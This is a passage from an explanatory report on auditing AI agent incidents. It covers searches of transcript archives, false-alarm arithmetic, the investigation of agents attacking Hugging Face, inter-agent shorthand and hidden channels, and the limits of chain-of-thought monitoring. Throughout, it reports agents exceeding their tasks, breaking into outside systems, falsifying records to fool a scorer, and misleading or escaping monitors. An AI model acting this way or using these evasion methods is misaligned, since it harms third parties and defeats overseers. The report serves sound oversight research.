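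When the agent overlooked the transcripts that included the January incident, the results would not have revealed the gap, because skipping a folder gives the same results as searching one with nothing in it. A simple precaution would be to list every collection in advance and compare the number of transcripts that exist with the number that a person or program has opened.

Anthropic's second search covered all of a much larger archive of roughly 481 million transcripts. These included every transcript from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as many training environments, evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity and logs of agents working for other agents. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%, which Claude reviewed in the second stage. The search found the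 four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

This two-stage design is common in medicine, where a cheap test picks out the people who need an expensive one. The first stage has to flag doubtful cases too, because the second is applied only to the cases the first flags. If each stage catches 95% of the true cases, and their misses are unrelated, the two together catch about 90%.

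Finding the four known incidents again is encouraging but weak evidence that the scan works. A scan that caught only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew by then what these four looked like, and all four came from the same partner's misconfigured environments. The first stage, a filter for web addresses, could have missed a different kind of incident, such as an agent damaging something inside the company's own network without touching the public internet.

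OpenAI has the same difficulty with its own retrospective review, which covered millions of runs. It says it used what it learned from the Hugging Face incident to get better at finding the types of behaviour involved. That should help the review find similar behaviour, but doesn't show how well it would find other kinds.

### Why rare cases are hard to find

Reading a random sample avoids the problem of an agent choosing where to look. Unfortunately, it works badly when the cases are rare. Among Anthropic's 141,006 runs, the July review found 6 that had reached real systems. In a random sample of 1,000 runs, each of the 6 has a chance of about 0.7% of being included. The chance of getting at least one is

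1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)⁶ ≈ 0.042,

or about 4%. Ninety-six such samples out of a hundred would contain nothing, and the auditors might well conclude that all was fine.

If auditors read 1,000 random runs and find no cases, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. That rules out a common problem, but 0.3% of 141,006 runs is still more than 400.

Auditors would need to read about 15,400 runs to have an even chance of catching at least one of the 6, and about 55,400 to have a 95% chance. Reading 55,400 runs at half an hour each would take one person about 14 working years. Even then, the auditors would probably miss something important. Four of the 6 runs were attempts at the same evaluation and attacked the same target, but the run in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package was the only one of its kind, and a sample of 55,400 would have only a 39% chance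 of including it.

Auditors can improve these odds by sampling more heavily where they expect trouble, such as in evaluations that ask a model to hack something. This is sensible, but it again requires them to guess where to look. When Anthropic ran the affected evaluations, it and its partner believed that the environments had no internet connection, and an auditor who still believed this might have given them low priority.

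Auditors can instead have software screen every transcript, but then they face false alarms. Even a program that caught all 6 affected runs and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others would produce about 1,410 false alarms, so only about 1 in 236 flagged transcripts would be a real case.

In general, if a fraction p of the transcripts are true cases, and the program catches a fraction r of them and wrongly flags a fraction f of the rest, then the share of alarms that are real is

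pr / (pr + f(1 − p)).

When p is tiny, the second term in the denominator dominates unless f is tiny too. The table shows how quickly this happens, using invented false-alarm rates and assuming that the program catches every true case.

| Transcripts screened | Affected runs | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Alarms to check per real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 141,006 | 6 | 1% | about 1,410 | about 236 |
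| 141,006 | 6 | 0.1% | about 141 | about 25 |
| 9.2 million | 7 | 0.1% | about 9,200 | about 1,300 |
| 481 million | 7 | 0.1% | about 481,000 | about 69,000 |

For half of the flagged transcripts in the archive of 481 million to be real cases, the program could wrongly flag only about 1.5 in every 100 million. No plausible filter is that accurate in one step, so Anthropic needed a second stage. Even after the first stage had removed 98% of the archive, a reviewer that made one error per thousand transcripts would still have left people with thousands to check.

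False alarms also wear people down. If the first 200 alarms turn out to be false, whoever reads number 201 will probably spend less time on it. Ranking the alarms by severity helps if the program can detect severity.

The METR and Redwood investigators had an easier job because they were searching a small set of transcripts already full of misconduct. Even so, when they used an AI classifier to find agents that had considered warning a human about what was going on, only 3 to 6 of its 10 hits were real. People could check ten hits by hand in an afternoon, but running the same classifier on Anthropic's whole archive might have produced millions of false alarms.

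### AI models as the auditor's readers

At present, the second stage of a big search usually relies on another AI model to read the records, and that model can be misled by what it reads. Anthropic tested new monitors that read the chain of thought of finished runs and look for sabotage and reckless behaviour. They would have caught the other incidents in the test, but they missed the one involving Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor concluded from this that no real harm was taking place. Anthropic says it is working to make its monitoring more robust to this.

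The miss is worrying because it was not random. If a persuasive rationalisation causes a monitor to miss one incident, the monitor may miss a whole series of similar ones, and running it again won't help. A monitor that overlooked one case in ten at random would catch most of the series.

METR and Redwood relied on AI readers even more heavily. Most of their analysis came from agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, often with a hierarchy of subagents. OpenAI raised their processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. OpenAI provided the model time free, and the investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth, or roughly $300 per transcript. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the three investigators could check only part of it.

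The investigators caught some of the agents' serious errors late. One agent left out a large amount of data when it prepared a figure for an early draft, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. When they asked an agent to search all the transcripts for anything interesting, many of its claims did not hold up when checked. Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes. They also say that, without AI, an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible in the time they had.

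The analysts also tended to err in the same direction, often adopting the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the episode, it said the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because the other agents on the message board had approved the plan. The investigators therefore warn that their report may be too charitable about the agents' reasoning and deception. They also suspect that the report exaggerates how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

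The investigators also could not rule out that the analysts were lying. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the two models in the incident and ran about 5% of the agents involved. Instances of it had knowingly cooperated with other agents in forbidden activity. The investigators worried that reading about this could make an analyst more inclined to side with the agents it was studying. They did not notice any lies but were not confident they would have detected them.

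How much this matters depends on the finding. The message-tracing test is fairly safe because the analyst had to point to a specific action in a specific transcript, which a person can check against the message. The finding that at least 96 transcripts contained false entries is similarly safe, and a charitable or dishonest reader would, if anything, have reported fewer.

Claims that something rarely happened are less reliable. The investigators report that agents very seldom reasoned about hiding from humans, as opposed to automated checks. This finding rests largely on searches by a model that tended to excuse such behaviour, and no quotation can confirm an absence. OpenAI also reports little evidence that the models tried to thwart human reviewers, but if it used similar models to read the same kind of transcripts, its report adds less support than a second report normally would.

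Auditors can reduce these risks while still using AI readers. They can plant transcripts with known misconduct among the real ones and count how many the reader finds. They can also have people read a random sample of transcripts, as well as those the AI recommends. A model from a different developer may make different mistakes, although it could share the tendency to accept claims in the transcripts as true. The investigators changed their instructions over the six days and got somewhat better results, but still regarded the analysis as a serious limitation.

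Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a post in which Greenblatt says the AI analysis was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Kahn concludes that using AI to monitor the chain of thought may not be a particularly effective defence. That conclusion goes a bit further than the evidence, because an analyst reconstructing a week of activity by 1,200 agents has a much harder task than a monitor that only needs to recognise that one agent is breaking into another company. The Mythos 5 case is stronger evidence for Kahn's worry, because the monitor had to judge only one agent and still got it wrong.

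### The dispute over the investigation's terms

OpenAI set the period that the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with them on seven questions, including one that OpenAI requested. The questions covered what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they collaborated and whether they tried to conceal their actions. They did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked.

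OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of its scope and terms. The investigators had collected more than 100 excerpts from the agents' chain of thought. OpenAI let them publish 30 word for word, and they had to paraphrase the others they used. They also couldn't run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had blocked access to it and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. They therefore couldn't resample that model to see what would have changed its behaviour.

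Kahn asks why the investigators had only six days on site and why OpenAI excluded the earlier break-outs and the later response from the investigation. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. Kahn wants a regulator that can compel AI companies to hand over evidence. An estimated 10% of message-board activity was missing from the transcripts the investigators received. Resets account for part of the gap, and some transcripts stopped early for reasons the investigators could not establish. Kahn slightly overstates this finding when he asks why OpenAI had failed to preserve about 10% of the logs.

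METR replies that the arrangement was valuable and set a good precedent. METR took no payment apart from the free model time. OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, let the investigators question nine of its researchers and invited them back twice. The report states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

The investigators also disclose that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, and there is no sign that they suppressed a finding. They published several that embarrassed OpenAI. But readers can't tell which sentences they softened, and an investigator who didn't need the company's goodwill would have less reason to soften any.

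The history of the drafts partly supports both sides. OpenAI had originally planned for two days. The first draft said that the data were too incomplete for confident conclusions, and OpenAI invited the investigators back. On 3 August they asked for a broader set of records, but OpenAI chose to continue with the records they already had because gathering the rest would take too long. The second draft said that the transcripts probably contained only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI confirmed this and supplied about 1,200 transcripts for a third visit. The investigators discovered the falsified tool calls only after receiving these transcripts. OpenAI deserves credit for responding, but under the terms it first offered, the public would not have learned from this investigation that agents had tampered with their own records.

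Anthropic has since given METR broader terms for investigating its four incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the incident period and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with the investigators. These terms address much of the complaint about time and scope, although Anthropic also chose its own investigator, and no law required it to have one.

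## Reading messages that AI agents send one another

When several agents are involved in an incident, their messages can show what each one knew and asked for. About 1,200 agents left more than 70,000 messages and files on the Hugging Face message board between 8 and 13 July 2026. The investigators had to find the messages among much more data and work out what they meant.

### From raw entries to messages

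Wijk and colleagues started with a copy of the roughly 20 million entries in the storage area that held the board. Agents usually began their messages with the letters "zz", so the investigators kept the 1.2 million entries that started that way. They and an OpenAI researcher also examined the other 18.8 million and concluded that these did not look like deliberate communication.

About 87% of the entries the investigators kept were pieces of files, because agents had cut each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The investigators grouped pieces with matching names, put them in order, joined them and tested whether the result was a valid file. They identified 5,855 files this way and decoded 4,489 of them. The rest were incomplete or damaged. They ran or inspected far fewer files than they decoded. That gap matters because, by their own measure, the most influential post on the board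 was a bundle of code.

They sorted the remaining entries with simple rules based mostly on the opening word. A message beginning with ASK counted as a question, for example, and one beginning with HOLD as coordination.

| Kind of message, 7 to 13 July | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 | 53% |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 | 27% |
| Results | 6,716 | 10% |
| Coordination | 3,810 | 5% |
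| Automated logs | 3,115 | 4% |

The first three rows add up to the investigators' figure of about 63,000 ordinary messages, and all five rows total about 70,000. Another 75,169 entries did not fit any category. Most of these were probably stray pieces of files, but some were real messages.

### One message, word by word

The first message on the board was `zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`.

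The letters "zz" kept messages together at the top of the list, and HELP marks a request. PHASEONE is short for PhaseOneDecompresserFuzzer, the program the agent had been told to attack, and ARV010841 is the flaw it was supposed to use. NO_CONSUMER means that no other part of the program uses the output of that flaw, so the flaw has no further effect. SEEK_IDEA is a request for suggestions. In ordinary English, the agent was asking, "I have to attack this program through this flaw, but nothing uses the flaw's output. Does anyone have an idea?"

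Anyone can guess what HELP and SEEK_IDEA mean, but to understand the middle of the message, a reader needs the agent's task and its transcript, in which the agent had concluded that the task was impossible. The agent later called itself PHASEONE10841, and another agent with the same task took a similar name. Until their third visit to OpenAI, the investigators thought PHASEONE in later messages referred to a phase of some large joint project, which would have been a natural reading for anyone who had only the board.

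### Tracing writers and readers

To recover the context, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol go through the transcripts in stretches and pick out from each the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read. A message counted as read only if the agent had done something substantial with it. The investigators then matched the two lists to find a writer, some readers and the circumstances for each message.

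The resulting collection had about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, more than the board appears to have held. Some were duplicates, and many were probably messages that agents had tried and failed to post. The collection is therefore better for studying what messages meant than for counting them.

The model also scored each reading from 1 to 5, based on how much the reader changed what it was doing. These scores can give quite different results from a plain count. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack on Hugging Face, but the share was about 90% among messages rated highly important.

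The investigators also traced how far instructions travelled. One coordinating agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents picked at random, 9 had received work from it, either directly or through other agents. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%, but even 15% is a lot of influence for one agent among 1,200.

An auditor who sees only the board can also get the history wrong. On 9 July an agent set up a personal inbox there, and nobody ever used it. About five hours later a second agent set up its own. The second agent probably thought of the idea independently, since its chain of thought describes the inbox as a new convention it might introduce. An auditor who hadn't read that chain of thought could conclude that it had copied the first agent.

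Any agent could post on the board under any name, so a name did not prove who wrote a message. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began to add cryptographic signatures, which let a reader check that two messages came from the same sender. By the end of that day, 19 agents had signed 429 messages, well under 1% of the total, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. To confirm who wrote nearly any other message, an auditor has to find it in the writer's transcript.

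### Why agents understood messages that classifiers got wrong

Wijk and colleagues often saw agents respond sensibly to messages that seemed to contain too little information. They suggest that the agents shared context because they were copies of the same or similar models, working on the same or similar tasks. For example, an agent that had just spent hours on a flaw with no usable output would need little explanation of NO_CONSUMER.

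This explanation seems plausible to me, but nobody has tested it. Investigators could show such messages to fresh copies of a model, some given a similar task and some not, and compare the interpretations. They may also have overestimated how well the agents understood one another, since a message that gets a sensible reply is easier to notice than one that nobody understands. Agents did sometimes get things wrong. One asked another to share an attack on a particular program, and the other replied that it had none.

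The automatic classifiers had much less context because they used only the wording of a message. To find messages addressed to a particular agent, the investigators settled on a strict rule that matched openings such as REPLY or ANSWER, followed by TO or FROM. The rule found 24,778 messages but missed questions addressed to an agent by name, so the true number is probably much higher. Another set of rules looked for signals that agents had arranged to send automatically when their work was scored. It found 351, but most were probably false alarms, because a signal an agent set off by accident looked just like a real one.

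The investigators also had a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sort messages into 56 kinds of work using their surrounding context. It was especially bad at distinguishing messages about tampering with transcripts from messages about tricking the scorer, so they merged the two groups. This was partly because the categories overlapped, since agents wanted to tamper with transcripts to trick the scorer. The investigators did the sorting at the last minute and did not check exactly what context the model had received.

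### A flat rate with worse contents

After the incident, OpenAI searched the chain of thought from one of the training runs that had contributed to the main model involved. It found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant during the run, but that more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, had become much more frequent.

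Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 runs in every million contain unauthorised messages at both the start and the end of training, but the number with serious ones rises from 2 to 20. Someone watching only the total would miss the increase. An operator therefore needs to grade messages by severity as well as count them, even though classifiers are worse at grading.

OpenAI gives no figures for these rates in its text, but it plotted the serious cases on an enlarged scale, so they were presumably still a small part of the total. The result also comes from a single training run. OpenAI believes the behaviour began when models that had learned to work together through an official tool kept doing so in settings where that tool was switched off. Training then reinforced it.

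### From plain text to shorthand

The messages described so far are all text, but some are much easier to read than others. The first note on OpenAI's shared server, from 12 May, was easy to understand: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By July, agents on the board were writing strings of abbreviations and task numbers that people could read only by consulting the transcripts.

Shorthand can drift much further from English. *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand*, a press report, describes experiments with GlossoGen, a platform from the University of Texas at Austin and the University of Edinburgh on which agents repeat a task together over many rounds. In one experiment, an instruction that began as a full English sentence shrank to "@D8fB", and the other agent still acted on it correctly. Nobody had told the agents to use a code, and they had no reason to hide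 anything. New languages appeared only when the agents were under pressure to be brief, could discuss their strategy between rounds and ran on the most capable models. Agents on weaker models could learn an existing language by watching others use it.

An auditor may be able to learn the shorthand in the same way. If the operator has kept the early rounds, the auditor can trace how the agents shortened the sentence to "@D8fB". An auditor who has only the last round must work from that string and whatever the other agent did next.

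People have exaggerated this kind of drift before. In the summer of 2017, news stories claimed that Facebook had shut down two chatbots because they had invented a secret language. The original paper, *Deal or No Deal?* by Mike Lewis and colleagues, reports no secret plan or emergency shutdown. The researchers trained a model on 5,808 conversations in which people bargained over books, hats and balls, then had it practise against a copy of itself to get better deals. When they let both copies keep learning, the language drifted away from human English, so they kept one copy fixed. The paper mentions the drift briefly, to explain that design choice.

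### Encoded text

Agents could also write in a cipher. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) tested whether investigators could read enciphered reasoning from a model's activations without knowing the cipher. They used ROT-13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so that "Albany" becomes "Nyonal". They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 85,500 examples until it reasoned in ROT-13 but still answered in English. It then correctly answered 72% of 50 questions that took several steps, such as naming the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born.

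Fang and Marks used the logit lens to decode the reasoning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that this method applies the network's last step, which turns activations into words, to activations from earlier layers. In the middle and later layers, the most likely word was often the English version of the word the model was about to write in cipher. The method worked best around layer 58. They kept only the high-confidence words and had a small language model turn them into readable prose. A larger model compared the result with the true reasoning and rated it well above versions made without the confidence filter.

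In one example, the filtered words included "so figure out capital city state where US president 190 was born". The gist is clear, but the question was about the president in 1905, and the last digit is missing. Such gaps could badly mislead an auditor trying to establish a date or an account number, particularly once another model has rewritten the fragments as fluent sentences.

ROT-13 is also an easy case because anyone can decode it by hand. Fang and Marks point out that their light retraining may have left the model's English-like activations mostly intact, and that a code that developed during reinforcement learning might not map onto English as neatly. They decoded a model's own reasoning rather than messages between agents. An auditor with the receiving model's weights could try the same method by feeding a message to that model and reading its activations, but the experiment doesn't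 show how well this would work.

### Activations passed directly between models

Some researchers have removed the text altogether. In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (2025), one model pauses partway through its computation, combines its activations with those of another model and continues. This improved results by up to 27.0% over exchanging text and used less than a quarter of the computation. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) passes the sender's last-layer activations through a small trained adapter and inserts them where the words of a message would go. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) needs no such training and got the best or joint-best score in 22 of 26 combinations of model and task.

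Activations are attractive as messages because they can carry more information than words can. *Beyond tokens* (2026) notes that they include intermediate reasoning, although the receiver needs a similar design to use them. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026), each message consists of four lists of 128 numbers. At 16 bits per number, that is 8,192 bits, whereas choosing one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits. In principle, one such message could hold as much information as about 550 tokens of text. An auditor who opened it would find only 512 numbers, with, in the words of *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), "no text to read, encoded or otherwise".

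Attempts to turn activations back into words have had mixed results. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) studied two models that do their intermediate reasoning in activations. Where the models needed this reasoning to reach a correct answer, the researchers could recover the expected steps at best 65% to 93% of the time. A second method, which did not require knowing the expected steps in advance, found a verified line of reasoning for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones. This limits its use to auditors, who mostly study failures.

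Fine details are also hard to recover. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested a tool that describes activations in words. Its descriptions favoured the true account over an account of a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the rival account differed from the true one in a single false claim, they favoured the true account only 60.2% of the time, in a test of 35 cases where guessing would give 50%. Such a tool might show an auditor that a message was about customer records without reliably showing whether the sender had asked to copy them or delete them.

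Auditors can test whether a message carries information about the problem at hand even if they can't read it. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) replaced the activations sent for one problem with activations that the same sender had produced for a different problem, and kept everything else the same. On a set of mathematics problems, the original messages had improved a small model's score by 15 percentage points. With messages from the wrong problems, 8.33 points of that gain remained, so only 6.67 points depended on what the sender had worked out about the problem at hand. With a larger model, most of the gain remained after the swap.

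After an incident, an auditor could use the same swap to test whether a particular message influenced the receiving agent. If the agent still takes the harmful action when given an unrelated message, the content of the original probably wasn't the cause. The test requires the receiving model, its exact input, and either the activations that were sent or enough of the sender's records to recompute them. An ordinary transcript stores only text, so it would not include the activations.

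## What a model's written reasoning shows about why it acted

Most agents still reason in ordinary words before they act, so an auditor who wants to know why an agent acted usually starts with its chain of thought. At the invented library, the agent's reasoning about duplicate entries fully matches its merging script. But suppose the librarian had also mentioned that the software licence covers only 39,500 members. That remark might have made the agent much more willing to merge entries without appearing anywhere in its chain of thought.

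Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what produced the action. Researchers also use a broader term, monitorability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful to a monitor. If an agent leaves out its motive but writes that it will now delete the backups, the monitor has enough to raise an alarm. A monitor can also be misled by faithful reasoning. An agent that mistook a company's live database for a practice target would describe it as a practice target, and the monitor might believe it.

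### Why the reasoning can leave out the cause

A model writes its reasoning one token at a time, like any other text, and training shapes it. In reinforcement learning, the reward usually depends on whether the model got the answer right or completed the task. Nobody checks whether the reasoning matches the computation that led to the answer, so the model can learn to write something that only looks like a good explanation, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it described carrying the 1.

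A model's written reasoning is more likely to be informative on hard problems. The model can do only a limited amount of computation before each token, so on a long problem it has to write down intermediate results and use them later, which makes the text part of the calculation. If the model can solve a problem without writing anything down, the text is optional and can contain any plausible justification.

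According to ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing any working, competition mathematics problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that take about 6 minutes. Unlike a mathematics problem, a break-in requires an agent to try things and react to the results. But an agent could in principle make a fairly complicated decision between two tool calls and leave no written trace of it.

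### Measuring faithfulness with planted hints

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions along with cues unrelated to the right answer. In one version, the correct option in every worked example in the prompt was (A). The models then tended to choose (A) for the new question too, and wrote plausible arguments for it that rarely mentioned the pattern. Those models wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt asked them to, but researchers have since run similar tests on models trained to reason at length.

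In an invented example, researchers ask a model 1,000 four-option questions. They then ask every question again, adding a line saying that a professor favours a particular wrong option. On 800 questions, the model's first answer differs from the professor's. With the added line, the model switches to the professor's option on 240 of those, and its reasoning mentions the professor in 60 of the 240. The simplest faithfulness score is 60/240, or 25%.

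Some of those switches may be due to chance, since a model doesn't always give the same answer twice. The researchers can estimate how many by counting switches to the other two options, which the hint does not explain. If the model made 40 of those, or 20 per option, then about 20 of the 240 switches to the professor's option were probably due to chance. That leaves about 220 switches caused by the hint. If all 60 mentions are among them, the score is 60/220, or about 27%.

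Anthropic published results from this kind of test in April 2025, in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in an average of 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false arguments for those answers without mentioning the hint. This is worse for an auditor than a simple omission, because a false argument hides the gap in the reasoning that a careful reader might otherwise notice.

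With scores this low, silence tells an auditor very little. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that the licence remark influenced the library's agent, and then finds no mention of it in the chain of thought. If the model mentions such influences 25% of the time, and never mentions a remark that had no effect, the chance falls only to

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.43.

Counting mentions may make models look less faithful than they are. Exame reports that Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can influence the written steps even when the model never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the mention test were faithful by other measures. If half of the 180 cases in the invented example where the model didn't mention the hint were faithful by these other measures, the score would rise from 25% to 62.5%.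 This objection to the scores is fair, but it doesn't help auditors much, because they would still have to work out from the steps that there had been a hint.

Auditors also have a harder job than these researchers, who knew where to look because they had planted the cause themselves. The library would first have to suspect the licence remark, and could then test that suspicion by resampling the run without it.

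### How well monitors can use the reasoning

An operator may not need to know everything that influenced a model if the reasoning is enough to reveal misconduct. OpenAI researchers built a set of tests for this in *Monitoring Monitorability*. In some, as in the hint test, a small change to the prompt changes the model's answer, and a monitor has to recognise that effect from the reasoning. Others test whether the monitor can detect something about the outcome, such as a harmful action, which is closer to what an auditor needs.

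The researchers also found that monitors did better when they could ask the model follow-up questions and read the reasoning it wrote in reply. An auditor can do the same weeks later by adding a question to an old transcript. Passi and Singh advise against asking agents to explain themselves, and Anthropic found that its models' answers depended on how it worded the question. But a monitor can check the answers for contradictions without believing them.

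In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how the oversight of AI was likely to change. They expected its foundations to erode unless someone intervened. AISI had measurements by December, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

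In one of these tests, AISI told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. The test doesn't show how often models would leave content out without being told to.

Monitoring only a model's actions doesn't solve the problem. AISI also had models try to escape a simulated closed environment while a monitor checked only their actions. In the version of the test with the weakest protections, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

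However, seeing the reasoning can make a monitor worse at catching violations. Exame describes another AISI simulation, in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra breaking rules. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's system card, the safety report it publishes with a model, does not explain the difference or give the number of records. AISI warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. AISI had little chance to test this because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models.

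Other researchers have found cases where the reasoning revealed problems that a monitor missed when it saw only the actions. An operator could therefore run each check twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either raises an alarm. In AISI's simulation, the two runs together would have missed at most 19% of violations. The operator would also have to investigate the false alarms from both.

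Developers report the same decline. Google DeepMind says that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions, and OpenAI reports a marked drop for GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi concludes that OpenAI's monitoring of reasoning has, or soon will have, little value where it matters. That seems a bit too pessimistic for now, since AISI still finds monitoring useful when misconduct is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. Thezvi also accepts that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. But AISI sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

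Developers may be able to use training to reverse a loss of monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its reasoning carries more information about its output, so that a reader can better predict the output. The method doesn't use a monitor, so it avoids directly training the model to fool one. It improved monitorability in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become less monitorable through earlier training. Still, reasoning can predict an action without revealing its real cause. If a model writes that everything around it is simulated and it may therefore continue, a reader can easily predict that it will continue, even if the stated reason isn't the real one.

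### What the Hugging Face agents wrote

The July 2026 break-in is the best evidence so far for relying on written reasoning. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents acknowledged in their chain of thought that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assigned tasks, and gave reasons for joining in anyway. The agent that handed out much of the work wrote, "We can coordinate broad coalition, but too many duplicate efforts." OpenAI says its models were "highly explicit" in their reasoning about trying to deceive the scorer.

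Auditors would have struggled to work out some of this from actions alone, because it is very hard to infer a motive from behaviour when the motive rests on a false belief. Without the reasoning, the false tool calls might have looked like attempts to hide from human investigators, when the agents were hiding from a scorer that they wrongly thought would read the calls.

OpenAI also used old reasoning to study how the behaviour had developed, and found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one of those runs, agents had also become more likely to probe computer systems they were not supposed to touch.

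Even with such open reasoning, investigators can disagree about motive. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. By then, the agents had a way to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would reject any they had obtained improperly. Their account explains why agents that had the answers kept going. OpenAI's account may fit the earlier stages better, when agents were asking one another for test material on Hugging Face. About 700 agents were involved, and they may not all have had the same motive.

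OpenAI estimates that its present monitor, which reads the available reasoning together with the tool calls, would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, given how much the agents wrote down. OpenAI now also expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. Under that rule, the responders of 27 June would probably have had to stop the evaluation. In preliminary tests, OpenAI also replayed some of the runs through auto-review, which checks an agent's riskier tool calls before they run. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

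### How Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded a monitor

Anthropic's replays had more mixed results. Its new monitor for finished runs missed the most serious incident because it accepted Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and showed the monitor only the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions, up from about 1%.

Anthropic also replayed the incidents through auto mode, a feature of its coding agent Claude Code that can block an action before it runs.

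| Incident | Monitor with reasoning | Monitor without reasoning | Actions auto mode would block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package | about 1% of actions flagged | about 50% | 66% |
| Opus 4.7 attacks a real company | about 50% during the attack | not published | 55% |
| Internal research model breaks into outside systems | caught after the model wrote about the harm | nothing flagged | 7% |

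If the 1% applies to the whole Mythos 5 run of nearly 1,900 actions, the monitor raised about 19 flags. Anthropic still thinks it would probably have missed the incident. Nineteen scattered flags could easily go unnoticed among the false alarms from other runs.

Mythos 5 wrote openly about its plan to publish the package, and at one point wrote that doing so on the real internet would be unacceptable. But it also wrote that the internet was simulated, which made the plan look harmless. The Hugging Face agents often wrote down their plan and acknowledged that it was out of bounds, so a monitor only had to believe what they wrote. In both cases, the reasoning was better evidence of what the agents would do than of whether they were allowed to do it.

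Anthropic has since found signs of bias in the model's reasoning, but the monitor could have made the same mistake even if the model's belief had been entirely sincere. The monitor needed to check the claim against the tool results, which contained plenty of evidence that the internet was real.

Detection was also easier for OpenAI's monitor because so many agents were involved. A monitor with only a 5% chance of flagging any one agent has a better than 99% chance of flagging at least one of 100, if the chances are independent. Mythos 5 was working alone, so there was only one run to catch. Having many agents would also help less if they all wrote the same persuasive excuse.

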